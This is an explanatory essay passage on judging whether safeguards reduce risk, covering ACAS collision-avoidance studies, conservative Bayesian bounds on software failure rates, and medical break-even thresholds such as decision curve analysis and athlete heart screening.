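With these models, the analysts could compare how each encounter ended with and without ACAS. They counted the near mid-air collisions and could easily separate the induced ones from the unresolved ones, which is very difficult after a real collision.

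The assumption that one near mid-air collision in ten would be a collision is a convention ("it is generally reckoned", as Raynaud and Arino put it) and may be wrong. If the same fraction applies with and without ACAS, it cancels out of the risk ratio, so an error in it would change the expected number of collisions but not the ratio.

The threshold for counting an encounter as dangerous matters much more. Carpenter reports that studies had produced risk ratios from 0.01 to about 0.3, but that one set of simulations in the late 1980s had produced a ratio of 4, which would mean that ACAS quadrupled the risk. He explains that instead of collisions, these simulations would have counted encounters with very large miss distances, such as 400 feet vertically and two nautical miles horizontally. ACAS often brings aircraft somewhat closer together when they were going to pass at a comfortable distance,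 so counting those cases as failures can make a useful system look dangerous.

### What the 2006 study found

For European cruising altitudes, Raynaud and Arino found a risk ratio of about 1.7%, which means ACAS cut the risk by a factor of about sixty. Applied to their base rate of 1.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours (the matching digits are a coincidence), that ratio gives about three collisions in 10 billion flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so they would take more than 130 years to fly 10 billion hours.

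The analysts reached 1.7% by two routes. The first was the simulation of typical operation described above. For the second, they started with how well the software performs when pilots nearly always comply, then allowed for other things that can go wrong. They used a branching diagram, called a contingency tree, that gives each event a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. The software and typical pilots alone gave a risk ratio of 0.7%. Faulty or limited equipment raised it to 1.0%, and conflicting instructions from controllers raised it to 1.8%. The chance that a pilot sees and avoids the other aircraft lowered it to 1.7%. The analysts took the probabilities from the best evidence they had and asked experts to check them, so the result depends partly on judgement.

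Induced collisions made up about a third of the remaining risk by this second method, and 20% by the first. A third of 1.7% is about 0.5% of the original risk, or roughly one induced collision in 10 billion flight hours. Raynaud and Arino considered this acceptable because the safety target for vertical separation at these altitudes is 50 fatal accidents in 10 billion hours. They also expected a software change then in preparation to remove most of the induced risk.

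The study's figures can also be used to assess the worry about false activations. Pilots visibly reacted to ACAS in 241 encounters during the 1.72 million hours of recordings. At the estimated base rate, there would have been only 0.3 near mid-air collisions in those hours without the system. Pilots therefore manoeuvred in about 800 encounters for every near mid-air collision that would have happened without ACAS. If the manoeuvre had caused a near mid-air collision in one in 800 of these encounters, ACAS would have done about as much harm as good. The induced risk in the study implies a rate of about one in 165,000, which is lower by a factor of about 200. If the induced rate stayed the same, the base rate would have to fall by that same factor before ACAS stopped being worth having at these altitudes.

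### How far to trust the parts

An expected 0.3 near mid-air collisions is less reassuring as the basis for a base rate, because the recordings were unlikely to contain even one to count. Raynaud and Arino instead derived the rate from the vertical gaps between aircraft as they passed each other in the recorded encounters. Fewer than 1% of those encounters, at most 11, had a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, the limit for a near mid-air collision. The method works only if aircraft about to collide move vertically in much the same way as aircraft that pass wide of each other. The analysts also smoothed the tables case by case where the data were thin.

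For European airspace as a whole, the analysts used a base rate from an earlier project as an input: 3 near mid-air collisions per 10 million flight hours. They adjusted the tables for lower altitudes until the model reproduced that rate. Carpenter warns that the most advanced methods are very sensitive to the assumed base rate, and that definite advice about the true rate has always been hard to get. Early studies avoided this problem by reporting only a ratio, but their results still depended on how often aircraft meet in ways that are difficult for the system to handle.

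The study's own variations show which other parts matter most.

| Assumption for European cruising altitudes | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Typical operation, with 10% of pilots not responding | 1.7% |
| 20% of pilots not responding | 4.9% |
| Only one of the two pilots responding in every encounter | 4.4% |
| All aircraft carrying ACAS and all pilots responding | 0.3% |
| Altimeters only as accurate as an older standard assumed | 2.4% |
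| Perfect altimeters | 1.6% |

The risk ratio depends little on altimeter error but heavily on how often pilots fail to respond, a rate estimated from about 80 advisories. If pilots fail to respond to 8 of 80, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 19%. At 19%, the risk ratio would be close to 5%, a reduction in risk of about twentyfold instead of sixtyfold. The four airlines that shared their recordings may also have better pilots than average.

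Encounters in which neither pilot responds account for 60% of the near mid-air collisions that remain in typical operation, or about 1% of the original risk. That 1% is what we would get if each pilot had a 10% chance of not responding, regardless of what the other did. But the two failures may be linked, because both pilots may be listening to the same controller. If a pilot were twice as likely to ignore the advice when the other pilot did, the risk ratio would rise from 1.7% to more than 2.5%.

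Encounters among three aircraft were even harder to study. An earlier European project had found only two usable ones, and Carpenter says the only convincing conclusion was that such encounters are extremely rare. Raynaud and Arino found nine and estimated that ACAS has to deal with two threats at once about once every 500,000 flight hours. They also built artificial three-aircraft encounters by joining pairs from the main model. ACAS reduced the risk in these by a factor of about fifteen on average, although in some arrangements the software did not work as its designers intended.

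None of these doubts comes close to reversing the main finding. Even if the true risk ratio were three times the estimate, ACAS would still remove about 95% of the collision risk at cruising altitudes. The method gives much firmer support to the claim that ACAS reduces risk overall than to any particular figure for the reduction.

The many favourable studies are connected, though, and should not be counted as separate confirmations. Raynaud, Arino and Carpenter all worked on the European study of 2002, and the 2006 study reused that project's base rate for the whole airspace and an updated version of its encounter model. If the shared method leaves something out, every study built on it will too.

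Carpenter recounts that in the late 1980s, simulations based on real radar recordings seemed to contradict the very optimistic results of the first American studies. Real encounters differed statistically from those the American analysts had assumed. At about the same time, engineers changed the software in a way that dealt with the concern. The chief advantage of working from measurable parts is that analysts can find a wrong assumption this way, without waiting for a collision.

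### Sixtyfold or fivefold

EUROCONTROL's safety case puts the reduction in collision risk at a factor of about five, much less than sixtyfold. The two figures are consistent because the sixtyfold reduction applies only to cruising altitudes, while the fivefold reduction covers European airspace at all altitudes. Raynaud and Arino's simulation of typical operation at all altitudes gave a risk ratio of 19.6%, and the safety case uses a later full-system estimate of 21.5%.

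ACAS is well suited to cruising altitudes, where all civil aircraft are expected to carry it and most fly straight and level, so the software can easily predict where they are going. Lower down, it has to deal with light aircraft that don't carry it and with airliners that are turning, climbing or descending. In the 2006 model, aircraft spend 61% of their flight hours at cruising altitudes but have less than 9% of their close encounters there. About two thirds of the encounters happen below 13,500 feet.

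A rough calculation separates the two regions. If the base rate is 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10 million hours at cruising altitudes and 3 overall, it must be about 5 lower down. Cruising altitudes then contribute 35% of the risk without ACAS. For the overall risk ratio to be 19.6%, the ratio at lower altitudes has to be

(19.6% − 0.35 × 1.7%) / 0.65 ≈ 29%

so the reduction there is only about three and a half times. About 97% of the risk that remains with ACAS lies below cruising altitudes. A passenger's aircraft passes through both regions on every flight, and the sixtyfold figure describes the part of the journey that was already safer.

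The estimate has also changed over time. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Final Report on Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, found that ACAS reduced the risk in European airspace by a factor of about three. They thought the share of the remaining risk caused by ACAS itself was large enough to need serious attention. Part of the later improvement probably comes from pilots, since the 2002 project used the old recordings, in which fewer than half had reacted. More aircraft also had to carry ACAS by 2006. EUROCONTROL warns against applying its result to other airspaces, because performance depends heavily on local traffic.

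Some simulations are designed to find a system's limits rather than measure its average performance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed about 8.4 million simulated encounters from a US government test centre, designed to stress version 7.1 of TCAS II. The range of speeds and accelerations extended somewhat beyond what is typical in American airspace, and the aircraft manoeuvred at the worst possible moments. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses that would rarely appear in a random sample of traffic. But the share of encounters that end badly does not measure collision risk, because the encounters were not chosen in proportion to how often they happen. Estimating a risk ratio still requires a model of real traffic.

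### The safety case for a system already in use

EUROCONTROL published its safety case several years after most European airliners had begun carrying ACAS. Much of the system's development predated modern methods of safety assessment, and no one had systematically listed the hazards it might create. The document's main claim is that ACAS operations are acceptably safe, which EUROCONTROL defines as meaning that the risk of an accident is substantially lower with ACAS than without it, and as low as is reasonably practicable. EUROCONTROL requires a substantial reduction because both the benefit and the harm are uncertain.

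The argument for ACAS has two parts. The success viewpoint covers how much risk the system removes when it works as designed. The failure viewpoint covers what reduces that benefit. The equipment might not work when a pilot needs it, so that it prevents fewer accidents, or it might create a new danger. An ordinary reliability assessment might miss such a danger, because a device can cause accidents while working as designed.

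The safety case also covers hazards other than mid-air collisions, which most of the earlier studies did not. Carpenter notes that those studies did not consider fire, or show that an advisory could never lead a pilot to fly into the ground, and left such matters to the authorities that certify equipment. The possibility of flying into the ground had caused heated debate among the designers. Carpenter thought it could happen over very steeply rising ground, but over fairly level ground only through a software fault or a mistake by the crew. Crews did continue to misunderstand whether an advisory meant climb or descend, and he considered this a significant concern.

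EUROCONTROL therefore compares the total risk of an accident with and without ACAS:

risk with ACAS = collisions that still happen + other accidents caused by ACAS + accidents unrelated to ACAS

The last term is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the comparison. To keep the middle term small, the designers gave priority to warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground, and ACAS stops issuing resolution advisories while one of these warnings is active. The manoeuvres ACAS requires are gentle enough for any aircraft that carries it. EUROCONTROL concluded that ACAS makes a negligible difference to other kinds of accident, leaving aside injuries to people on board during a manoeuvre. It acknowledged that a fully quantified risk model would provide further assurance.

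EUROCONTROL acknowledged in its safety case that, after years of routine use, it had no direct evidence from real operations that ACAS had achieved the claimed reduction in risk. It relied mainly on predictions and expected to keep doing so for as long as the system is in service. Fowler and Thomas (2012), in *Safety Case for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, likewise call it impractical to measure the actual reduction.

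Someone who holds the strict view could fairly object that nobody has checked the forecast of a fivefold reduction. The parts of the forecast are easier to check, and experience has corrected several of them, including how pilots respond and how accurate altimeters are. Monitoring can also reveal particular defects. Carpenter describes close encounters that occurred about once a month with an early version, when one pilot followed ACAS and the other followed a controller. Analysts then worked out that the same thing could happen even if both pilots obeyed ACAS, which made it harder to blame the second pilot, and a revised version fixed the problem. The reports and the analysis were more persuasive together than either would have been alone.

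All this depends on someone continuing to measure. EUROCONTROL normally claims that a system is acceptably safe and will remain so, but here it claimed only that ACAS was acceptably safe. The arrangements for monitoring ACAS had changed in 2007, and nobody had formal responsibility for the overall process. EUROCONTROL expected pilots' responses to become less consistent over time, and without continued monitoring it would be increasingly unsure whether its claim still held. In the simulations, raising the share of pilots who don't respond from 10% to 20% nearly tripled the remaining risk at cruising altitudes.

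The parts must also be independent enough to combine. ACAS operates independently of air traffic control in most respects, but both rely on the same pilot to act and on the same transponder. The shared transponder was a factor in the 2006 collision over Brazil.

### The collision near Washington

A specialist quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's article praised TCAS II, saying there had been no commercial mid-air collision since the American mandate of 1990. That record ended on 29 January 2025, when a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but no instruction to climb or descend, because TCAS II does not issue one so close to the ground.

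According to EUROCONTROL, a descending aircraft receives no resolution advisories below 900 feet, and a climbing one receives none below 1,100 feet. The designers set these limits because an instruction to descend at such a height could cause a crash, and any sudden manoeuvre is unwelcome during a landing. Resolution advisories therefore neither prevent nor cause collisions below these heights.

The European calculations could not have tested this choice, because the lowest layer of the 2006 encounter model begins at 1,000 feet and the collision would happen at 300 feet. The estimates of a fivefold and a sixtyfold reduction therefore don't cover the last minute or so before landing, though this doesn't make them less accurate.

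In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, asked for a study of whether the limit could be lower. Newer software may make lowering it easier. The Flight Safety Foundation reported simulations in which ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, was 10 to 20 times better at avoiding near mid-air collisions once aircraft had lost their proper separation. But this general improvement does not establish that advisories at 500 feet would do more good than harm. Aircraft near an airport often fly close together on purpose, so false activations could be frequent, and a pilot has little height to recover from a bad advisory.

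A useful study would need recordings of low-altitude traffic, including helicopters, and evidence of how pilots respond while they are busy landing. It would have to count crashes into the ground as well as mid-air collisions. One option is to issue only instructions that don't take an aircraft lower. TCAS II already does this within a narrow band. Once a descending aircraft reaches 1,000 feet, the system stops issuing instructions to descend, but it continues to give other resolution advisories until 900 feet.

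## The view that prior confidence and failure-free use can bound the risk

Aviation analysts could divide a mid-air collision into events they could measure. It is harder to do this for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, because its failures come from design faults that nobody has found yet. Engineers can test the software, and they know how carefully its makers designed and checked it, but neither kind of evidence is enough alone. Reliability researchers at City, University of London have worked out a way to combine the two.

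Supporters of this view include Littlewood and Strigini, who argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. They and their colleagues think good evidence from design and checking justifies some confidence before a system enters service, and each demand it handles without failure justifies a little more. Where the assessor has no opinion, they think the calculation should assume the worst case.

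In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Few people can honestly state a whole prior. Strigini and Povyakalo point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software see few systems and almost no failures.

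Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, therefore ask the assessor for only one or two statements about the prior. Many priors fit those statements, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever one gives the worst answer once the test results are included.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst prior that fits this belief puts the other 1% on a system that always fails, so the expected probability of failure is about 1 in 95. Fifty demands without a failure bring it down to about 1 in 1,750. But it can never fall below 1 in 2,000, however long the system runs, because the worst prior puts the 99% at that value. To get a lower figure, the assessor must also state some confidence that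 the probability of failure is below a smaller value.

### The simplest bound

The most useful addition is a probability of perfection, which is the assessor's confidence that the system will never fail in its intended use. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier to support than a very low failure rate, though it may sound like a bolder claim. Someone who has examined a simple program and a proof of its correctness can reasonably think that its makers may have got it completely right. It is much harder to explain why a program that certainly has faults should fail only once in 10 million demands.

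Let t be the assessor's confidence that the system never fails, and suppose the assessor says nothing else. The remaining 1 − t could belong to any probability of failure, so put all of it on a single value, q. A perfect system is certain to survive n demands, and an imperfect one survives them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After n demands without a failure, the expected probability of failure on the next one is

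(1 − t) × q(1 − q)ⁿ / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The denominator is at least t, so the whole expression is at most (1 − t)/t times q(1 − q)ⁿ. That last product is small when q is tiny, because the system hardly ever fails, and small when q is large, because the system would probably have failed already. It peaks at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is just under 1/(e × n). Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the fraction of accidents prevented. Spreading the 1 − t over several values of q cannot help, since an average is never above the peak. So

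expected probability of failure ≤ (1 − t) / (t × e × n)

With t = 0.9 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 4 in a million. For 1,000 demands, the formula gives 41 in a million, close to the 39 in a million that Bishop and colleagues obtain from the full expression.

The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a system just good enough to have passed every test. After 10,000 failure-free demands, that prior leaves a 96% chance that the system is perfect and a 4% chance that it fails about once in 10,000 demands. A prior that puts the 10% on a system that always fails looks more pessimistic, but one successful test would rule out that possibility and leave the assessor certain that the system is perfect.

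### Why the rule of three gives a larger number

For the same 10,000 demands, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, more than seventy times the conservative bound. The gap exists mostly because the two numbers measure different things. The rule of three gives a 95% limit on the system's true probability of failure and uses no prior opinion. The conservative bound limits the average probability of failure across everything the assessor still thinks possible, including the likely case that the system never fails.

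For a like-for-like comparison, we can compute the 95% limit that the same 90% confidence in perfection would support. The worst prior now puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the limit, which gives a limit of about 0.75/n, or 7.5 in 100,000. Prior confidence has therefore lowered the limit by a factor of four. The rest of the difference comes from reporting an average instead of a limit.

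An authority that wants the fewest expected accidents needs the average, but a regulator who wants to know how bad the system could plausibly be needs the limit, and would be misled by the average of 4 in a million.

The bound also requires that the system has never failed. A single failure proves that the system is imperfect, so t drops to zero and the argument no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless system when it fails and look for the fault.

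### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Anyone who changes a safeguard has a record for the old version and little or none for the new one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how far the old system's record can count as evidence for the new one. They assume that both systems do the same job in the same environment, and that the new one has completed n independent tests without failing. They also assume that the assessor has some knowledge of the old system and is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse.

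An assessor might be 95% confident that the old system never fails and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts don't overlap, so they add up to 15% and leave 85% confidence that the new system never fails. After 10,000 failure-free tests, the new system's expected probability of failure is at most 6 in a million. If the assessor is only 50% confident that the old system never fails, that limit rises to 37 in a million.

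Sometimes the old system has a record long enough to support a complete prior. Littlewood and colleagues show that using this prior for the new system is optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better. The table gives the new system's expected number of failures per 100,000 demands in one of their examples, where the old system averages about 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Old system's prior reused | Worst case, certain it is no worse | Worst case, 90% confident it is no worse |
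|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 50 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 11 |

Testing exposes very bad systems quickly but mediocre ones only slowly. If the old system might have been very bad, its replacement may be mediocre, which is an improvement but makes the remaining faults harder to detect.

Doubt about the improvement matters more as testing goes on. If the assessor allows a 10% chance that the new system is worse than the old one, this doubt raises the worst-case risk by less than a third after 1,000 tests, but more than fourfold after 100,000. No further testing can then bring the worst-case risk below about 9 in 100,000, because the worst prior consistent with that doubt excludes the most reliable possibilities.

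### Safe use somewhere else

A "proven in use" argument is that a system with a good record in one setting will be about as safe in another. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue that IEC 61508 is too strict in rejecting any earlier record once the system or its pattern of use has changed, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant but not worthless. Their method covers changes to the system, its environment or both.

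One of their cases is an extra safety monitor that can trigger the protective action by itself. Whenever the system with the monitor fails to act, the original would have failed too, so adding the monitor cannot make such failures more frequent, whatever the mix of demands. They allow for a small doubt, because additions have occasionally made systems less reliable. This is a strong argument about unresolved risk, but it doesn't address induced risk. The monitor also gives the system one more way to act when there is no danger, and a count of failures to act leaves out any accidents caused by acting unnecessarily.

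Induced accidents, which the safeguard itself causes, need a separate claim based on hours of ordinary operation instead of demands. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a device never causes an accident in ordinary operation. After about 2.4 million hours without an induced accident, the simple bound puts the expected induced rate below 1.7 per 100 million hours, the base rate for European cruising altitudes. The rule of three needed 180 million hours for its 95% limit. An assessor could not use the simple bound for ACAS, because analysts already know that ACAS causes some collisions, so the starting confidence is zero. For another device, a proof that the software is correct would not justify the 90% confidence, because a safeguard can cause accidents while working exactly as designed.

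Salako and colleagues give a numerical example about a self-driving car that has driven without a fatal accident in one city and is about to move to another. Its makers want 95% confidence that it causes no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. They are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times better than that in each city. Using this confidence and nothing from the first city, they would need 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident in the second. (The rule of three would require 300 million.)

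Now suppose they are also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. The formula in the paper gives these requirements:

| Miles without a fatal accident in the first city | Miles then needed in the second |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Safe miles in the first city help a great deal at first, but too many make the result worse. Ten billion of them are strong evidence that the car is superb there. But nothing the makers have said rules out that a car this good in the first city is slightly too dangerous in the second, and the worst prior assigns the 5% doubt to exactly that case. The authors expect readers to find this belief absurd. They advise an assessor who gets such a result to look again at the evidence, which may justify a further statement that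 rules it out.

If the makers are only 80% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, they would need about 87 million miles in the second city, more than if they had ignored the miles from the first.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

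### What caution costs

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) treat every prior that fits the assessor's statements as a separate problem and find the worst answer among them. Earlier papers solved such cases one at a time, but Salako and Muhammad give a general solution that also applies when some tests have failed.

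They compare two assessors who want to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands. The first gives equal weight to every possible probability of failure, and needs 4,602 demands without a failure. The second agrees with the first on how likely the probability of failure is to fall in each of three ranges (below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000), but doesn't specify how belief is spread within each range. This assessor needs 46,861 demands. The first assessor needs over 40,000 fewer because of the added assumptions about the shape of the prior. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 for the first assessor and 52,320 for the second.

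The calculations so far assume that tests are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. In their main example, the target is no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor gives a 5% chance that failures tend to come in clusters and the same chance that they tend to be spread out.

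At first the doubt makes almost no difference. But as failure-free tests accumulate, worst-case confidence that the system meets its target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because the results may be clustered. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result, so a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure has a 99.9% chance of passing them all, however many there are. If the tests were independent, an imperfect system would eventually fail. The longer no failure comes, the more reason the assessor has to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checks on the results are missing failures.

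Negative correlation, where failures are spread out, has no noticeable effect. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that some prior confidence in perfection would largely solve the problem, which makes sense because a perfect system also passes any number of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a few failures can also help by allowing confidence in the target to grow towards certainty, whereas an unbroken run of successes would not.

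### Where the prior confidence comes from

These results depend on numbers such as the 90% confidence in perfection. If the evidence justified only 50%, the simple bound after 10,000 demands would be 37 in a million instead of 4, and the assessor would need 90,000 demands to bring it back down to 4. The bound holds whatever the unstated parts of the prior are, but it assumes the stated part is right.

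One way to justify the prior confidence is to look at other products of the same development process. Ten perfect products out of ten would be enough to support 90% under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. But nobody can observe that a product is perfect, only that it has run for a long time without revealing any faults.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest settling for "quasi-fault-freeness", a probability of failure so low that it hardly affects the result. In the example, replacing "never fails" with "fails once in 10 million demands" would raise the 4 in a million to only about 4.1 in a million. The weaker claim is easier to believe, though the assessor still needs a reason to think that the new product resembles the old ones. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, use the operating record of earlier, similar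 systems as evidence about a new one.

Mathematical proof is another source of prior confidence. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers the risks that the specification may be wrong and that the tools that check the proof may contain errors. Many developers rely instead on having followed a demanding standard. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes experiments to test whether this justifies confidence that software is free of faults.

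Confidence in an improvement is even less well supported. Engineers in several industries rely on the idea, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified that confidence. They suggest using the record of past changes, such as how often an attempt to fix a fault has made a program less reliable.

Sizewell B is a rare case where this kind of judgement was later tested. The accepted figure for the plant's protection software, 1 failure in 1,000 demands, rested mostly on how its makers had developed and analysed it. After the plant was licensed, engineers tested the software extensively on a realistic mix of demands, and the results supported the figure. One success at a fairly modest level of reliability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experts can judge when software has a 90% chance of being perfect.

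The approach suits simple safeguards best. Self-driving software has already had fatal failures, so *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* assumes that its failure rate can't be lower than some minimum and aims for "safe enough". *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing machine-learned driving software with a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning. Engineers could verify the separate system by conventional methods, which would justify more prior confidence in it than in the driving software.

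### Whether past use resembles future use

Confidence in perfection carries over to a new setting more easily than a failure rate does. A system that handles every possible demand correctly will still do so when the mix of demands changes, provided that the new setting brings no new kinds of demand. An imperfect system may do much worse if the demands it handles badly become more frequent. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to adjust the limit when the mix of demands in testing differs from the mix in use, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

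New kinds of demand are more dangerous, because the old record contains no information about them. Littlewood and colleagues cite the guidance equipment of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no harder on it. They could not have discovered this mistake from the mathematics alone. A cautious assessor might have had 90% confidence in the belief instead of 100%, but would still have had to think of a reason to doubt it.

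The record may also be less informative than it looks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car, and that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. In the paper's illustration, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A less detailed log would show four failures without distinguishing the two kinds, and the paper finds that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

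False interventions are hard to record. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, usually in a simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that this reconstruction is right.

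## The view that the base rate need not be known: break-even points in medicine

The reliability engineers' bounds depend on a belief about how often a system fails, which the assessor has to justify. A doctor choosing a preventive treatment has a similar problem, because nobody knows exactly how likely a particular patient is to fall ill. Medical researchers noticed that the doctor can sometimes decide without knowing the exact risk. They calculate the treatment's break-even rate and ask only whether the patient's risk is plausibly above it.

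*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a stroke or serious bleeding in 1% of the people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug breaks even for a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. A doctor who thinks a patient's risk is between 15% and 30% doesn't need a better estimate, since the drug does more good than harm anywhere in that range.

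### Treatment thresholds

In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a threshold for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Let P be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × H. Setting the two equal and solving for P gives

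treatment threshold = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. If it is 99 times the harm, the threshold falls to 1%.

This formula suits a disease that the patient either has or doesn't have. But many treatments aim to prevent an event, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold is then the harm of treatment divided by the proportional reduction in risk, which is the same h/e that gives a safeguard's break-even rate. Using the first formula here counts the event twice, once as the disease and once as its consequence, and may set the threshold too high.

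Doctors do not always derive their thresholds this way. Many guidelines on blood clots call a 30% risk of recurrence over five years high and a 3% risk low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how anyone had calculated those figures.

A doctor who can order a test has a third option besides treating and doing nothing, so Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

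### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006, applies the same reasoning to a whole group of patients. It measures the net benefit of a test in true cases found, after a deduction for false alarms:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, and prevalence is the share of the group who have it. The weight w is the number of true cases that would make up for one false alarm. It equals the odds at the treatment threshold, so a threshold of 10% gives 10/90, or 1/9.

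Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of men who may need a biopsy for prostate cancer. One man in ten has a dangerous tumour, and a further test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 men, the test finds 40 of the 100 dangerous tumours and raises 90 false alarms among the other 900. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous tumour has a risk threshold of 10%, so each needless biopsy counts as a ninth of a tumour found. The net benefit of the test is 40 − 90/9 = 30, equivalent to finding 30 tumours per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies. If the doctor biopsied everyone, the net benefit would be 100 − 900/9 = 0.

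Other doctors and patients may have different thresholds, so analysts repeat the calculation for each reasonable value. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men.

| Threshold | Biopsy men who test positive | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 18 | −125 | 0 |

Someone very worried about cancer should skip the test and have the biopsy. For the other two thresholds, the test is the best choice.

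Now suppose nobody knows how common dangerous tumours are in this group. If the doctor's threshold is 10%, and the test is harmless and equally accurate at any prevalence, using the test is the best policy whenever the prevalence is between 2.7% and 14.3%. A rough idea of the prevalence is enough to decide whether to use the test, unless the prevalence is close to one end of that range.

The weight w also includes a judgement about whether treatment helps. A false alarm leads to a needless biopsy, but finding a tumour is valuable only if treating it helps the patient. Vickers and colleagues explain that most decision curves leave the effect of treatment implicit in the threshold. This is reasonable if doctors already know that treatment works. Otherwise, they have no sound basis for choosing w and can't use the formula to decide whether to test. The more recent *Evaluating clinical utility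 of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* extends the method to diseases with more than two possible outcomes, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### Heart screening for young athletes

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and can reveal some of the inherited conditions that kill apparently healthy young people. Florida began requiring one for high-school athletes on 1 July 2026. Legislators proposed the law after Chance Gainer, an 18-year-old football player, died (WUWF, *Florida's Second Chance Act now requires EKGs for student athletes*, 2026). Students need the test only once, before they first compete (University of Miami Health System, *Back to School*, 2026).

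Estimates of the base rate for young athletes vary about three hundredfold, from one sudden cardiac death in 917,000 to one in 3,000, according to The Medical Republic's *Heart screening fails the test*. For young people in general, most studies find 1 to 2 such deaths per 100,000 a year, the UK National Screening Committee reports in *Screening for cardiac conditions associated with sudden cardiac death in the young* (2019). The committee, which advises the British government on screening, warns that death certificates tend to give too high a figure because they record the cause of death but not whether it was sudden.

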